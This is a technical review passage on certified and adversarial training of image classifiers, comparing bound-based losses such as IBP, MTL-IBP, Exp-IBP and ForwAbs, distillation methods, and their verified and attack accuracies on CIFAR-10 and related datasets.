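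A single ReLU can make the guaranteed margin jump. Linear relaxations such as CROWN bound the output a = ReLU(z) of each unstable ReLU from below with a straight line. The usual rule picks a ≥ 0 if the range of z reaches further below zero than above it, and a ≥ z otherwise. Suppose the margin is ReLU(z), with z between −0.6 and u. If u is 0.59, the rule picks a ≥ 0 and the guaranteed margin is 0. If a small weight update moves u to 0.61, the rule picks a ≥ z and the guaranteed margin drops to −0.6. IBP gives 0 in both cases. CROWN is usually tighter than IBP over a whole network, but the gradient used in training doesn't account for jumps like this one.

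The paradox that tighter bounds can give worse training results has exceptions. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, quotes CTBench results for CROWN-IBP, which trains on somewhat tighter bounds than IBP. Its verified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 was 32.59%, below IBP's 35.28%, but on TinyImageNet it was 22.14%, above IBP's 19.82%. De Palma also cites Balauca and colleagues (2025), who smoothed the loss to make training with tight relaxations possible. This makes sense if the shape of the loss, rather than tightness itself, causes the trouble.

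### One setting that moves from attack to bound

De Palma and colleagues proposed that good certified training depends less on the particular bound than on being able to choose any point between attack and bound. They call a family of losses L_α expressive if it meets these conditions for every α from 0 to 1:

- L_α is never below the attack loss and never above the bound loss.
- L_α changes continuously with α and rises as α rises.
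- L₀ is the attack loss, and L₁ is the bound loss.

Here α is the over-approximation coefficient, not the step size of an attack. Setting α = 0 removes the bound and leaves plain adversarial training, or FGSM training if the attack is FGSM. Setting α = 1 removes the attack and leaves IBP training.

SABR, which Müller and colleagues introduced in 2023, meets this definition by changing the size of the box that IBP has to bound. It processes each image as follows:

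1. Run an attack over the full box to find x_adv.
2. Move x_adv towards the clean image, where necessary, until every coordinate is within (1 − α)ε of its clean value.
3. Place a small box of radius αε around that point. The second step guarantees that the small box fits inside the full one.
4. Compute IBP bounds on the small box and take their cross-entropy.

The small box shrinks to the attacked point at α = 0 and fills the whole region at α = 1. For values in between, it can leave out the worst-case input. In the tent network, with the clean input at 0.1 and ε = 0.7, FGSM returns 0.8. At α = 0.5 the small box is [0.1, 0.8], where the left neuron is always off, so the SABR loss is 0.598 for every v. At v = 2 the true worst-case loss is 0.798, but SABR with this α gives no gradient that would repair the network. The small box reaches below zero only when α exceeds 4/7.

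CC-IBP keeps the full box and mixes margins instead. For each wrong class i it computes

(1 − α)·m_i(x_adv) + α·m̲_i,

where m̲_i is the margin guaranteed by IBP, and then takes the cross-entropy of the mixed margins. MTL-IBP mixes the two losses:

L_MTL = (1 − α)·L(x_adv) + α·L_IBP.

For the tent network at v = 1, the FGSM loss is 0.598 and the IBP loss is 0.913. With α = 0.1, the MTL-IBP loss is 0.9 × 0.598 + 0.1 × 0.913 = 0.630. With α = 0.5, it is 0.756. The table also includes the vulnerable network with v = 2.

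| Loss | v = 1 (robust) | v = 2 (vulnerable) |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM (α = 0) | 0.598 | 0.598 |
| MTL-IBP, α = 0.1 | 0.630 | 0.670 |
| MTL-IBP, α = 0.5 | 0.756 | 0.956 |
| IBP (α = 1) | 0.913 | 1.313 |
| True worst case | 0.598 | 0.798 |

Both networks have the same FGSM loss, but including even a small share of the IBP loss makes their total losses differ. At v = 2 and α = 0.1, the derivative of the MTL-IBP loss with respect to v is 0.044, a tenth of the IBP derivative, so gradient descent lowers v, though more slowly than under pure IBP.

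No single α makes the loss accurate for both networks. At v = 2 the loss matches the worst case when α is about 0.28, but at v = 1 it exceeds the worst case for any α above 0.

CC-IBP and MTL-IBP differ most when a network resists the attack easily but has a poor bound. With an attacked margin of 5, a guaranteed margin of −1 and α = 0.5, CC-IBP averages the margins to 2, which gives a loss of only 0.13. MTL-IBP averages the losses, 0.007 and 1.313, to get 0.66, so it still penalizes the poor bound heavily. De Palma and colleagues prove that the MTL-IBP loss is never below the CC-IBP loss at the same α.

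### The effect of α on CIFAR-10

De Palma and colleagues trained networks over a range of α and tested each on the first 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images. Clean accuracy fell steadily as α rose. The share of images verified as robust using IBP alone generally rose, though not for MTL-IBP at 8/255. In some settings, accuracy under attack and verified accuracy under branch-and-bound rose at first and then fell.

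The α that gave the best trade-off between clean and verified accuracy depended heavily on the radius. At 8/255 it was about 0.5 for both losses, while at 2/255 it was about 0.01 for CC-IBP and between 0.001 and 0.01 for MTL-IBP, whose clean accuracy fell more steeply as α grew. This is consistent with how much a verifier can improve on the IBP bounds after training. At 2/255, as in CTBench, branch-and-bound can make up for very loose IBP bounds. At 8/255 it can do less, so nearly all of the tightness has to come from training. For the final MTL-IBP network at 8/255, IBP alone proved 34.64% of images robust, and the full verifier raised the total only to 35.44%.

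These experiments help show how much bound loss a single-step network needs before a verifier can handle it, a question the CTBench results left open. At 2/255, MTL-IBP with FGSM as its attack and α = 0.004 reached 62.67% verified accuracy. De Palma later ran a verifier on a network of the same design, trained only on PGD examples, and proved 1.2% of 500 images robust. The two networks had different training schedules, and the MTL-IBP recipe includes an initialisation and a penalty that keep IBP bounds from growing early in training. Even so, a weight of less than half a percent on the bound seems to account for most of the difference. Such a small weight can have this much effect because the bound loss is large whenever the IBP bounds are loose.

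The choice of α can matter more than the choice of loss. Müller and colleagues trained SABR on TinyImageNet with α = 0.4 and reported 28.85% clean and 20.46% verified accuracy. De Palma and colleagues retrained it with α = 0.01 and a stronger ℓ1 penalty on the weights, and got 38.68% and 25.85%, close to the accuracies of their own CC-IBP and MTL-IBP networks. This supports their view that the range a loss can cover matters more than its exact form, although the stronger penalty may explain part of the gain.

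Fan and Li had already combined both objectives in 2021 with AdvIBP, which trains on the attack loss and the IBP loss jointly and uses a specialised optimiser to balance them. They also tried a fixed, equal mix, which is MTL-IBP at α = 0.5, but only as a baseline inside a compute-intensive procedure that trains the network layer by layer. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, that baseline had an IBP accuracy of 26.22% while AdvIBP reached 33.43% verified accuracy, which made the specialised optimiser look necessary.

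De Palma and colleagues got about 34.6% IBP accuracy from the same equal mix by training the whole network at once, with the initialisation and penalty mentioned above. Fan and Li's baseline therefore seems to have performed poorly because of its training procedure, not its fixed weight. Tuning α made a larger difference at 2/255, where an equal mix gives the bound far too much weight. There, MTL-IBP reached a verified accuracy of 63.24%, compared with 48.34% for AdvIBP. MTL-IBP also took about 5 hours to train on CIFAR-10, compared with a published 147 hours for AdvIBP, though on different hardware.

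### Matching the worst case is not the goal

Several combined methods, including SABR, were designed to approximate the worst-case loss as closely as possible. If that were the right aim, the best α would be the one whose loss is closest to the worst case. To test this, De Palma and colleagues trained on 80% of the CIFAR-10 training images and held back the rest.

They used a close upper bound in place of the exact worst-case loss. To compute it, they ran branch-and-bound for 15 seconds on each wrong class for 100 held-out images and put the resulting margins into the cross-entropy formula. For each method, they then picked one α that minimised the sum of this branch-and-bound loss and the ordinary clean loss, and another that made the training loss match the branch-and-bound loss as closely as possible. They retrained on all the training images and measured clean and verified accuracy on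 the test set.

| ε | Loss | α with lowest total loss | Clean / verified | α with closest match | Clean / verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | CC-IBP | 0.01 | 79.95% / 63.70% | 0.003 | 81.93% / 61.12% |
| 2/255 | MTL-IBP | 0.007 | 79.26% / 63.33% | 0.003 | 79.86% / 62.43% |
| 2/255 | SABR | 0.01 | 79.69% / 63.33% | 0.003 | 81.48% / 60.01% |
| 8/255 | CC-IBP | 0.5 | 53.62% / 35.11% | 0.7 | 51.45% / 35.29% |
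| 8/255 | MTL-IBP | 0.3 | 57.15% / 33.84% | 0.3 | 57.15% / 33.84% |
| 8/255 | SABR | 0.4 | 57.23% / 33.47% | 0.7 | 51.95% / 35.01% |

At 2/255, the closest match to the worst-case loss gave lower verified accuracy than an overstated loss for all three losses. The reason may be the same as in the tent network, where training on the exact worst-case loss would stop lowering v long before IBP could prove the network robust. An overstated loss keeps tightening the bound, which makes the later proof easier.

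The evidence at 8/255 is weaker. For CC-IBP and SABR, the closest match had slightly higher verified accuracy but lower clean accuracy. It counts as worse only because De Palma and colleagues judged each network by the sum of the two.

The recipe at 2/255 also departs from the theory. De Palma and colleagues computed the bounds at 2/255 but allowed attack perturbations of up to 4.2/255, because this improved the results. An attacked point can then fall outside the 2/255 box and have a higher loss than the worst case inside it. In their SABR runs, the small box could lie well outside the region where the network has to be robust. SABR still did well, which is hard to explain if it works by enclosing the worst-case input.

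### How strong the attack has to be

De Palma and colleagues also compared training with eight-step PGD, with randomly started FGSM, and with no attack, where the clean image replaces the attacked one. Without an attack, they raised α to keep the networks verifiable. Each accuracy cell gives clean and verified accuracy on CIFAR-10, and the times are for MTL-IBP.

| ε | Attack | CC-IBP | MTL-IBP | Training hours |
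|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | None | 82.12% / 38.80% | 81.22% / 36.09% | 2.6 |
| 2/255 | FGSM | 80.22% / 62.94% | 79.70% / 62.67% | 3.0 |
| 2/255 | PGD | 80.09% / 63.78% | 80.11% / 63.24% | 4.9 |
| 8/255 | None | 57.95% / 33.21% | 55.62% / 33.62% | 4.0 |
| 8/255 | FGSM | 53.71% / 35.27% | 53.35% / 35.44% | 4.7 |
| 8/255 | PGD | 53.12% / 35.17% | 53.30% / 35.19% | 7.9 |

At 2/255, adding FGSM raises verified accuracy by 24 to 27 points and training time by about 15%. Replacing FGSM with PGD adds less than one point and makes training over 60% longer. At 8/255, FGSM does as well as PGD. The small differences in FGSM's favour are no larger than the variation between repeated CC-IBP runs, which had a standard deviation of about 0.3 points.

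The bound limits how much a stronger attack can contribute, because no attack inside the box can cause a loss above the IBP loss. If training brings the IBP loss close to the FGSM loss, PGD can't find points with a much higher loss than FGSM does. This is roughly what happens at 8/255, where IBP alone proves robustness for nearly every image that the full verifier can. At 2/255 the IBP bounds are loose, so the loss at points FGSM misses can be further above the FGSM loss, and PGD helps a little.

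The bound also removes the reward for gradient masking. IBP covers the points that the attack misses, so making adversarial examples harder for the attack to find does not lower the IBP loss.

De Palma and colleagues used an FGSM step of 10ε in most of their runs. After clipping, this has the same effect as the 2ε step with which RS-FGSM collapsed at 8/255 in Wong and colleagues' experiments. With the IBP term, the networks trained at 8/255 kept about 35% verified accuracy, so they did not collapse. Shortening the step to the recommended 1.25ε changed little. For CC-IBP, clean accuracy rose from 53.71% to 54.75% and verified accuracy fell from 35.27% to 34.77%.

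De Palma and colleagues suggest that the IBP term prevents catastrophic overfitting, but they call this speculation. The comparison includes no run without the IBP term, and their networks also had a different design and were trained with a gradually increasing radius. The runs at 2/255 are weak evidence either way, because plain FGSM training doesn't usually collapse at radii that small.

### Learning from a robust teacher

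Even with an attack in the loss, certified networks remain less accurate than adversarially trained ones. Two papers from 2026 try to narrow this gap through knowledge distillation, in which a student network is trained to imitate a teacher network. The teacher is adversarially trained, and the student has the same architecture but trains partly on a bound.

De Palma has the student imitate the teacher's features, the values that feed into the last affine layer. His method, CC-Dist, builds on CC-IBP and uses the same α. For each feature it computes IBP limits over the whole box and the value at the attacked point, then mixes them:

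upper = (1 − α)·h(x_adv) + α·h_max

lower = (1 − α)·h(x_adv) + α·h_min.

For each feature, the target t is the teacher's value on the clean image. The penalty takes the larger of (upper − t)² and (lower − t)² and sums it over all features. CC-Dist adds this penalty to the CC-IBP loss with a fixed weight. At α = 0, the penalty compares the student's features on the attacked image with the teacher's on the clean image. At α = 1, it bounds how far the student's features anywhere in the box can be from the teacher's features on the clean image.

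The next table gives clean accuracy, accuracy under AutoAttack and verified accuracy, averaged over six runs. ImageNet64 is ImageNet with its images reduced to 64 × 64 pixels.

| Data and ε | CC-IBP | CC-Dist |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 79.83 / 69.03 / 63.51 | 81.59 / 70.62 / 64.43 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 54.13 / 36.06 / 34.89 | 55.18 / 36.40 / 35.05 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 41.31 / 30.00 / 26.45 | 43.86 / 32.30 / 27.61 |
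| ImageNet64, 1/255 | 26.41 / 16.75 / 13.56 | 28.62 / 18.35 / 14.12 |

Verified accuracy rises by about one point or less, and clean accuracy by up to 2.6 points. The two methods' 95% confidence intervals don't overlap, except for the two robustness figures at 8/255, where distillation made no clear difference. De Palma also added distillation to SABR and MTL-IBP. Both gained clean accuracy at 2/255 and on TinyImageNet, but neither clearly improved at 8/255.

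De Palma ran branch-and-bound on the first 500 test images for each teacher, whereas CTBench used ten images for its PGD networks. On CIFAR-10, the verifier proved 1.2% of images robust for the teacher at 2/255 and none at 8/255, compared with 64.4% and 35.8% for the students. The teacher results confirm CTBench's "about zero" for CIFAR-10. On TinyImageNet, the verifier proved 17.4% robust for the teacher and 32.6% for the student. If CTBench's PGD network had a verified accuracy similar to this teacher's, the verifier would still fail on all ten images about 15% of the time. De Palma trained the TinyImageNet teacher with an ℓ1 penalty five times as strong as the one used for the CIFAR-10 teacher at 2/255. The stronger penalty may have made the network easier to verify, as an ℓ1 penalty did for the MNIST networks of Xiao and colleagues.

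Melis and colleagues have the student imitate the teacher's class probabilities instead of its features. The loss of their method, AD-CERT, is

(1 − α)·KL(teacher on x ‖ student on x_adv) + α·L_IBP,

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities agree and positive otherwise. This is MTL-IBP with a softer attack loss. Ordinary adversarial training pushes the probability of the correct class towards 1, so it always rewards a larger margin. AD-CERT stops at the teacher's level of confidence. If the teacher gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 and one other class 0.1, the ideal margin between them is log 9, or about 2.2. Melis and colleagues suggest that this gives a smoother objective. At α = 0, AD-CERT is distillation and not adversarial training on the true labels, so it doesn't meet the strict definition of an expressive loss.

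Training a student to match its teacher only on clean images does not transfer the teacher's robustness. Melis and colleagues removed the IBP term and trained students on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. A student trained this way had 0.52% accuracy under AutoAttack, while the teacher had 42.48%. When the student's output on attacked images was trained to match the teacher's output on the clean originals, it reached 41.64%. The attack was also necessary in De Palma and colleagues' experiments at 2/255.

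AD-CERT's verified accuracies are 65.08% on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, 35.84% at 8/255 and 28.19% on TinyImageNet. These exceed the best earlier results for ReLU networks by 0.48, 0.32 and 0.31 points. Melis and colleagues also report a gain of up to 5.40 points over CC-Dist, but this is measured against their own rerun of it. The rerun reached 59.80% at 2/255, compared with the 64.60% De Palma had reported. They attribute the shortfall mainly to the choice of teacher. But at 8/255, CC-Dist's verified accuracy varied by only about one point across four teachers, so other differences in the set-up may have contributed.

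The smaller gains are harder to judge because they come from single networks and both papers compared settings on the test images. Melis and colleagues repeated training only at 8/255, where AD-CERT averaged 35.78% over three runs (standard deviation 0.15) and MTL-IBP averaged 35.05% over three runs (standard deviation 0.90). Using a teacher trained only on clean images still gave 35.37% at that radius, so part of AD-CERT's advantage may come from soft targets in general rather than the teacher's robustness.

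Distillation adds little computation to training the student. AD-CERT uses a single-step attack at 8/255 and on TinyImageNet, and each update needs only one extra forward pass through the teacher. But the teachers come from multi-step training, so the whole procedure is no longer single-step. De Palma limited the added computation on CIFAR-10 by training his teachers for only 30 epochs.

The students are much less accurate than their teachers on clean images. At 2/255, the CC-Dist student had 81.55% clean accuracy and its teacher 88.23%, and at 8/255 the figures were 55.13% and 78.16%. De Palma suspects that ReLU networks have a fundamental limit at the larger radius. SortNet, a network built so that its outputs can't change faster than its inputs, reaches 40.39% verified accuracy at 8/255, almost five points above any ReLU network in his comparison, with a similar clean accuracy of 54.84%.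 At 2/255, SortNet's verified accuracy is 56.94%, much lower than that of the combined methods.

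## Exp-IBP and ForwAbs: bounds that keep single-step training from collapsing

MTL-IBP includes a bound to make proofs possible, but the bound may also help when the goal is only to withstand attacks, because it covers points that a single-step attack misses. De Palma, Durand and colleagues tested this in 2024 by training the same networks with attacks, with bounds and with both, then running AutoAttack on each. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 24/255, seven-layer networks trained with N-FGSM, the single-step attack with strong noise, had 0.23% accuracy under AutoAttack. Ten-step PGD training gave 15.14%, and pure IBP training, which uses no attack, gave 16.73%.

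### Interval bounds after attack training

The idea came from measuring the IBP loss of networks trained only on adversarial examples. The table gives this loss on CIFAR-10, averaged over five runs, for CNN-7, the seven-layer network common in certified training.

| Training | ε = 8/255 | ε = 16/255 | ε = 24/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| N-FGSM | 1,910,000 | 2,930,000 | 3,310,000 |
| PGD-5 | 1,720,000 | 1,010,000 | 213,000 |
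| PGD-10 | 979,000 | 357,000 | 26,000 |

When a margin is very negative, the cross-entropy roughly equals the margin's absolute value, so a loss of a million means that IBP guarantees only that the margin stays above about minus a million.

On a fixed network, a larger box can only raise the IBP loss. After PGD training, the IBP loss falls as ε grows, so training at a larger radius must produce very different weights. The loss rises with ε after N-FGSM training, but the size of the rise is uncertain because some runs collapsed and results varied widely.

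De Palma and colleagues connect this to local linearity. Multi-step training keeps the loss closer to linear across the box, and they argue that this tightens the interval bounds. The measurements show only a correlation, but they suggested lowering the IBP loss directly to see whether one attack step would then be enough.

### Why MTL-IBP is hard to tune on deep networks

Most research on the collapse uses PreActResNet18, an 18-layer network, with a short training schedule. IBP's ranges widen from layer to layer, so its loss grows sharply with depth. At ε = 24/255, the average IBP loss before training is about 11,000 for the five-layer CNN-5, 867,000 for CNN-7 and 2.2 × 10¹⁶ for PreActResNet18.

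MTL-IBP adds α times the IBP loss to an attack loss of about 2. With α = 0.01 on PreActResNet18, the bound term starts at about 2 × 10¹⁴, so the attack loss has no influence. An α of about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ would bring the bound term down to 1, but once training had reduced the IBP loss to 100, the same α would make it 5 × 10⁻¹⁵, too small to have any effect. De Palma and colleagues found the same two failures on a toy network whose bounds double at every layer, where the MTL-IBP loss either exploded or became indistinguishable from the attack loss.

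Exp-IBP multiplies the two losses instead of adding them:

L_Exp = L(x_adv)^(1−α) · L_IBP^α.

This is a weighted average of the logarithms of the losses. Cutting the IBP loss to a tenth therefore lowers L_Exp by the same proportion (about 4.5% with α = 0.02) whether the IBP loss started at 10¹⁶ or at 100. For an attack loss of 2.3 and an IBP loss of 2.2 × 10¹⁶, Exp-IBP gives a loss of about 4.8, which an optimiser can handle.

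De Palma, Bunel and colleagues introduced Exp-IBP with MTL-IBP in 2023. They proved that the Exp-IBP loss meets their definition of an expressive loss and never exceeds the MTL-IBP loss at the same α. In the tent network with v = 2 and α = 0.5, for example, the Exp-IBP loss is 0.886 and the MTL-IBP loss is 0.956. Exp-IBP therefore needs a larger α for a similar effect. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, it gave its best trade-off between clean and verified accuracy near α = 0.1, and small changes in α made a large difference.

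Exp-IBP had no clear advantage over MTL-IBP in verified accuracy on CNN-7. It reached 61.65% at 2/255 and 35.04% at 8/255, compared with 63.24% and 35.44% for MTL-IBP. The long schedules and special initialisation of certified training keep the bounds small enough for either loss to work.

De Palma, Durand and colleagues tuned Exp-IBP and MTL-IBP on PreActResNet18 to maximise IBP accuracy at 8/255, with N-FGSM as the attack. Exp-IBP reached almost 20%, and its IBP training loss fell from over 10¹⁷ to 2.67 between the first and second epochs. MTL-IBP stayed near 0%, even though α and the radius of the bounded box rose gradually from zero over 25 of the 30 epochs. Larger values of α caused numerical errors or networks that assigned every image to the same class. CC-IBP and SABR failed in the same way.

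### ForwAbs: one pass with absolute weights

Exp-IBP requires interval bounds, which take about as long to compute as two forward passes. This adds little to the running time of ten-step PGD but a lot to that of a single-step attack. De Palma and colleagues therefore proposed ForwAbs, a penalty that takes one forward pass.

IBP tracks both the centre and the half-width of each neuron's range because it needs the centre to work out how much of the range a ReLU cuts off. A ReLU can narrow a range but never widen it. Leaving the ReLUs out therefore gives widths that are too large but still valid, and the centres are no longer necessary. Write d₁ for the widths after the first affine layer and d_k for the widths after layer k:

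d₁ = 2ε|W₁|**1**

d_k = |W_k| d_(k−1),

where **1** is a vector of ones. The loss for a network with n layers is

L_ForwAbs = L(x_adv) + λ · (sum of the entries of d_n).

Computing the ForwAbs penalty takes one forward pass through a copy of the network that has absolute weights and no biases or ReLUs. The penalty equals 2ε times the sum, over all paths from an input to an output, of the product of the absolute weights along each path. An ordinary ℓ1 penalty adds up the absolute weights without multiplying them along paths. De Palma and colleagues found that a strong ℓ1 penalty on PreActResNet18 did not lower the IBP loss nearly as much as ForwAbs did.

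In the tent network with ε = 0.7, both hidden neurons have width 1.4, so the ForwAbs penalty before multiplying by λ is 1.4(1 + v). At v = 2 it is 4.2, about twice the margin width of 2.0 that IBP computes. The FGSM loss does not depend on v, but the penalty rises with v, so any positive λ lowers v and eventually repairs the network. ForwAbs is even less selective than IBP, however. At ε = 0.1 the left neuron is always off around this input, so IBP no longer penalises v, but ForwAbs still does. Apart from the effect of batch normalisation, the ForwAbs penalty is the same for every image.

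The penalty multiplies weights through every layer, so its size depends strongly on depth. The best λ was on the order of 10⁻⁸ for CNN-5 and 10⁻²⁴ for PreActResNet18. With the penalty, a training epoch takes only slightly longer than with N-FGSM alone, while Exp-IBP and MTL-IBP take almost as long as five-step PGD.

### Preventing the collapse of plain FGSM

Plain FGSM is the attack most likely to cause a collapse, so De Palma and colleagues tested it first. They trained PreActResNet18 on CIFAR-10 for 30 epochs. At a perturbation radius of 8/255, accuracy under a multi-step attack suddenly fell to nearly zero about halfway through training. At 24/255, it was zero by the third epoch, while accuracy under FGSM was high. Adding MTL-IBP, Exp-IBP or ForwAbs prevented the collapse at both radii.

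The three methods prevented the collapse with very different bounds. Exp-IBP worked only when it made the IBP loss extremely low, which gave the network some IBP accuracy. At 8/255, this made the network less robust to attacks than those trained with the other two methods, but at 24/255 it was the most robust. MTL-IBP and ForwAbs prevented the collapse at 8/255 without making the bounds nearly as tight. All three methods also worked at 24/255 when the network used a smooth activation function instead of ReLUs.

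These runs show that the bounds can prevent a collapse, but not how reliably. De Palma and colleagues tried several coefficients directly on the test set and, for each method, plotted the successful run with the smallest coefficient.

They also trained CNN-7 on the single-step attack alone, five times in each setting, a comparison the 2023 experiments lacked. The table compares the accuracy of these networks under AutoAttack with the best result from the 2023 networks, whose loss included a bound.

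| Data and ε | Attack alone | Attack and bound |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 83.84% | 98.48% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 0.00% | 94.02% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 0.00% | 36.50% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 28.92% | 28.46% |

At the two larger radii, training on the attack alone collapsed every time, so the bound very probably prevented collapse there. The MNIST result at 0.1 varied so much between runs that some of them probably collapsed too. On TinyImageNet, training on the attack alone did not collapse, and the bound did not improve robustness.

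### Larger radii and shallower networks

N-FGSM is harder to improve on, because its noise already prevents collapse at moderate radii. De Palma and colleagues used it as the attack inside Exp-IBP and ForwAbs and tuned both on held-out images at a radius of 24/255. The table gives the percent accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 at that radius after 30 epochs.

| Network | Exp-IBP | ForwAbs | PGD-5 | PGD-10 |
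|---|---|---|---|---|
| PreActResNet18 | 13.67 | 12.92 | 12.39 | 15.83 |
| CNN-7 | 14.50 | 14.98 | 13.29 | 16.03 |
| CNN-5 | 15.26 | 14.36 | 12.94 | 15.28 |

Exp-IBP improves as the network gets shallower, and on CNN-5 it matches ten-step PGD. On PreActResNet18 its lead over five-step PGD is about as large as the variation between runs. Exp-IBP was also clearly more robust than N-FGSM on CNN-5, where N-FGSM did not collapse, so the bound can improve robustness even when there is no collapse to prevent.

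Early stopping is a simpler alternative. On PreActResNet18 at 20/255, the best epoch of N-FGSM training averaged 12.80% on held-out images, while Exp-IBP and ForwAbs ended at 15.88% and 14.22%. The confidence intervals overlap, so the advantage of the two bounds is uncertain. On CIFAR-100 at 24/255, early stopping did as well as either bound.

### A longer schedule on CNN-7

The largest gains came with a 160-epoch schedule, taken from certified training, that gradually raises the perturbation radius during the first half. Each table cell gives CNN-7's accuracy under AutoAttack and its IBP accuracy, in percent, averaged over five runs.

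| Training | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CIFAR-10, 16/255 | CIFAR-10, 24/255 | CIFAR-100, 24/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N-FGSM | 37.76 / 0.00 | 7.13 / 0.00 | 0.23 / 0.00 | 0.02 / 0.00 |
| PGD-5 | 37.32 / 0.00 | 18.19 / 0.00 | 11.47 / 0.00 | 5.52 / 0.00 |
| PGD-10 | 40.14 / 0.00 | 21.13 / 0.00 | 15.14 / 0.00 | 6.15 / 0.00 |
| ForwAbs | 37.92 / 0.00 | 17.61 / 0.00 | 14.39 / 0.46 | 4.31 / 0.00 |
| IBP | 29.43 / 29.02 | 21.72 / 21.62 | 16.73 / 16.56 | 3.78 / 3.67 |

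Exp-IBP reached 38.44% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, 20.72% at 16/255 and 14.79% at 24/255. It beat PGD-5 at all three radii but PGD-10 at none. Pure IBP scored higher than Exp-IBP at 16/255 and 24/255. Because pure IBP is Exp-IBP with α = 1, this suggests that the search had not found the best α. When De Palma and colleagues replaced N-FGSM with PGD-5 inside Exp-IBP, accuracy at 24/255 rose to 16.45%, five points above PGD-5 alone.

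At 24/255, no stronger attack could reverse the IBP-trained network's lead over the PGD-10 network. The IBP-trained network's true robust accuracy is provably at least 16.56% under IBP, while the PGD-10 network's can't exceed 15.14%. At 16/255, the lead is only half a percentage point, and the confidence intervals overlap.

A zero in the second position means that IBP on its own did not prove any image robust. A stronger verifier might still prove many robust, as branch-and-bound did for CTBench's MTL-IBP network at 2/255.

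With only the IBP proofs, the PGD-10 network's true robust accuracy at 8/255 could be anywhere from 0 to 40.14%. A complete verifier would probably not prove much, since branch-and-bound proved nothing for De Palma's adversarially trained teacher at this radius. A complete verifier's results on the Exp-IBP and ForwAbs networks are harder to predict. Their IBP losses at 8/255 (49,000 and 20,500) are 20 to 50 times lower than PGD-10's but still far too high for IBP to prove anything. For N-FGSM at 24/255, no verifier can prove more than 0.23%, because AutoAttack has already broken everything else.

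### Where the bounds cost too much

Clean accuracy falls sharply when the bounds are tight. On CIFAR-10 at 24/255, the IBP network classified 23.51% of unperturbed images correctly, compared with 39.99% for PGD-10. Its IBP loss was 2.22, barely below the 2.30 of a network that gives all ten classes equal scores. A network that always predicted the same class would have 10% clean and verified accuracy, so 16.73% is a modest result.

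The loss of clean accuracy depends on the radius and on what the method is tuned for. At 8/255, Exp-IBP needed an α of only 0.005, and its clean accuracy was 76.30%, one point below N-FGSM's. For PreActResNet18 on CIFAR-10 at 20/255, small coefficients prevented the collapse with little loss of clean accuracy, but tuning for the highest accuracy under AutoAttack led to a larger loss.

The bound-based methods mostly failed to help on CIFAR-100. They stopped N-FGSM from collapsing on PreActResNet18, but reduced average robustness at radii below 24/255. On CNN-7 with the long schedule, PGD-10 beat IBP, Exp-IBP and ForwAbs by about two points or more. ELLE, which penalizes local nonlinearity, produced far more robust networks than all three at every radius tested on PreActResNet18, whereas on CIFAR-10 the bound-based methods matched or beat it from 20/255 upwards. De Palma and colleagues suspect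 that the network lacks the capacity to separate CIFAR-100's 100 classes while keeping its bounds tight.

On SVHN, N-FGSM did not collapse at any tested radius, but adding MTL-IBP caused a collapse at 12/255. De Palma and colleagues attributed this to the sensitivity of MTL-IBP's loss on deep networks and left the method out of their later experiments. They also initialised the MTL-IBP networks differently from the N-FGSM ones, which could have contributed, although Exp-IBP and ForwAbs used the same initialisation as MTL-IBP and did not collapse.

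The coefficients also need careful tuning. For ForwAbs on CNN-5, a first search selected a λ about a billion times too large, which gave high IBP accuracy but poor robustness to attacks. On PreActResNet18, a coefficient that had prevented the collapse showed signs of failing when the researchers split the training data differently. Each extra tuning run uses some of the time that single-step training saves.

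At 8/255, where most researchers compare methods, training can avoid the collapse without a bound. N-FGSM remained stable on CNN-7, and the weight resets that Pan tested on an 18-layer network also avoided the collapse.

### Does certified training reduce robustness to attacks?

*How robust accuracy suffers from certified training with convex relaxations* (De Bartolomeis, Clarysse and colleagues, 2023), an earlier comparison, was much less favourable to certified training. It found that certified training was worse than multi-step adversarial training on clean images and under AutoAttack in most of its tasks. Besides IBP and CROWN-IBP, the comparison included COAP, which uses linear relaxations that are tighter than intervals, and Fast-IBP, which is IBP with a shorter schedule and a better initialisation. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack for the paper's residual network on CIFAR-10,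 in percent.

| ε | Adversarial | COAP | CROWN-IBP | IBP | Fast-IBP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 62.2 | 57.3 | 50.2 | 47.4 | 52.4 |
| 4/255 | 49.4 | 39.1 | 36.0 | 38.6 | 41.5 |
| 8/255 | 30.2 | 22.5 | 32.7 | 29.2 | 32.5 |

Adversarial training was clearly ahead at the two smaller radii, but CROWN-IBP and Fast-IBP were slightly ahead at 8/255. On MNIST, Fast-IBP was the most robust method at every ℓ∞ radius. At 0.4, its accuracy was 89.6%, compared with 67.9% for adversarial training.

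De Bartolomeis and colleagues attribute certified training's usual disadvantage to unstable ReLUs, which loosen the bounds during training. In their experiments, a larger perturbation radius, a smaller distance between the classes, and perturbations that can point more directly at the boundary between classes all went with more unstable ReLUs and a wider gap between certified and adversarial training. They varied the distance between classes by moving two concentric spheres of artificial data closer together. They acknowledge that nobody can change the number of unstable ReLUs while holding everything else fixed, so these results don't prove that unstable ReLUs cause the gap.

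Their claim about the radius seems to contradict the CNN-7 results, where IBP overtook PGD-10 as ε grew, but they tested it mainly with COAP and with perturbations limited in total length (ℓ2) instead of per pixel. In their own per-pixel results on CIFAR-10, Fast-IBP is nearly 10 points behind adversarial training at 2/255 but 2 points ahead at 8/255. So the effect of the radius depends on the bounding method and the kind of perturbation.

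Tuning explains much of the remaining disagreement. De Bartolomeis and colleagues used each method's published settings, which its inventors had chosen for provable robustness. Unlike those four methods, Exp-IBP includes an attack with an adjustable weight, and the choice of α changes the result. The most robust of the 2023 networks, which De Palma, Bunel and colleagues had tuned for verified accuracy at 8/255, reached 36.50% under AutoAttack. Tuning Exp-IBP for AutoAttack instead raised this to 38.44%, but IBP could then no longer prove robustness on any input.

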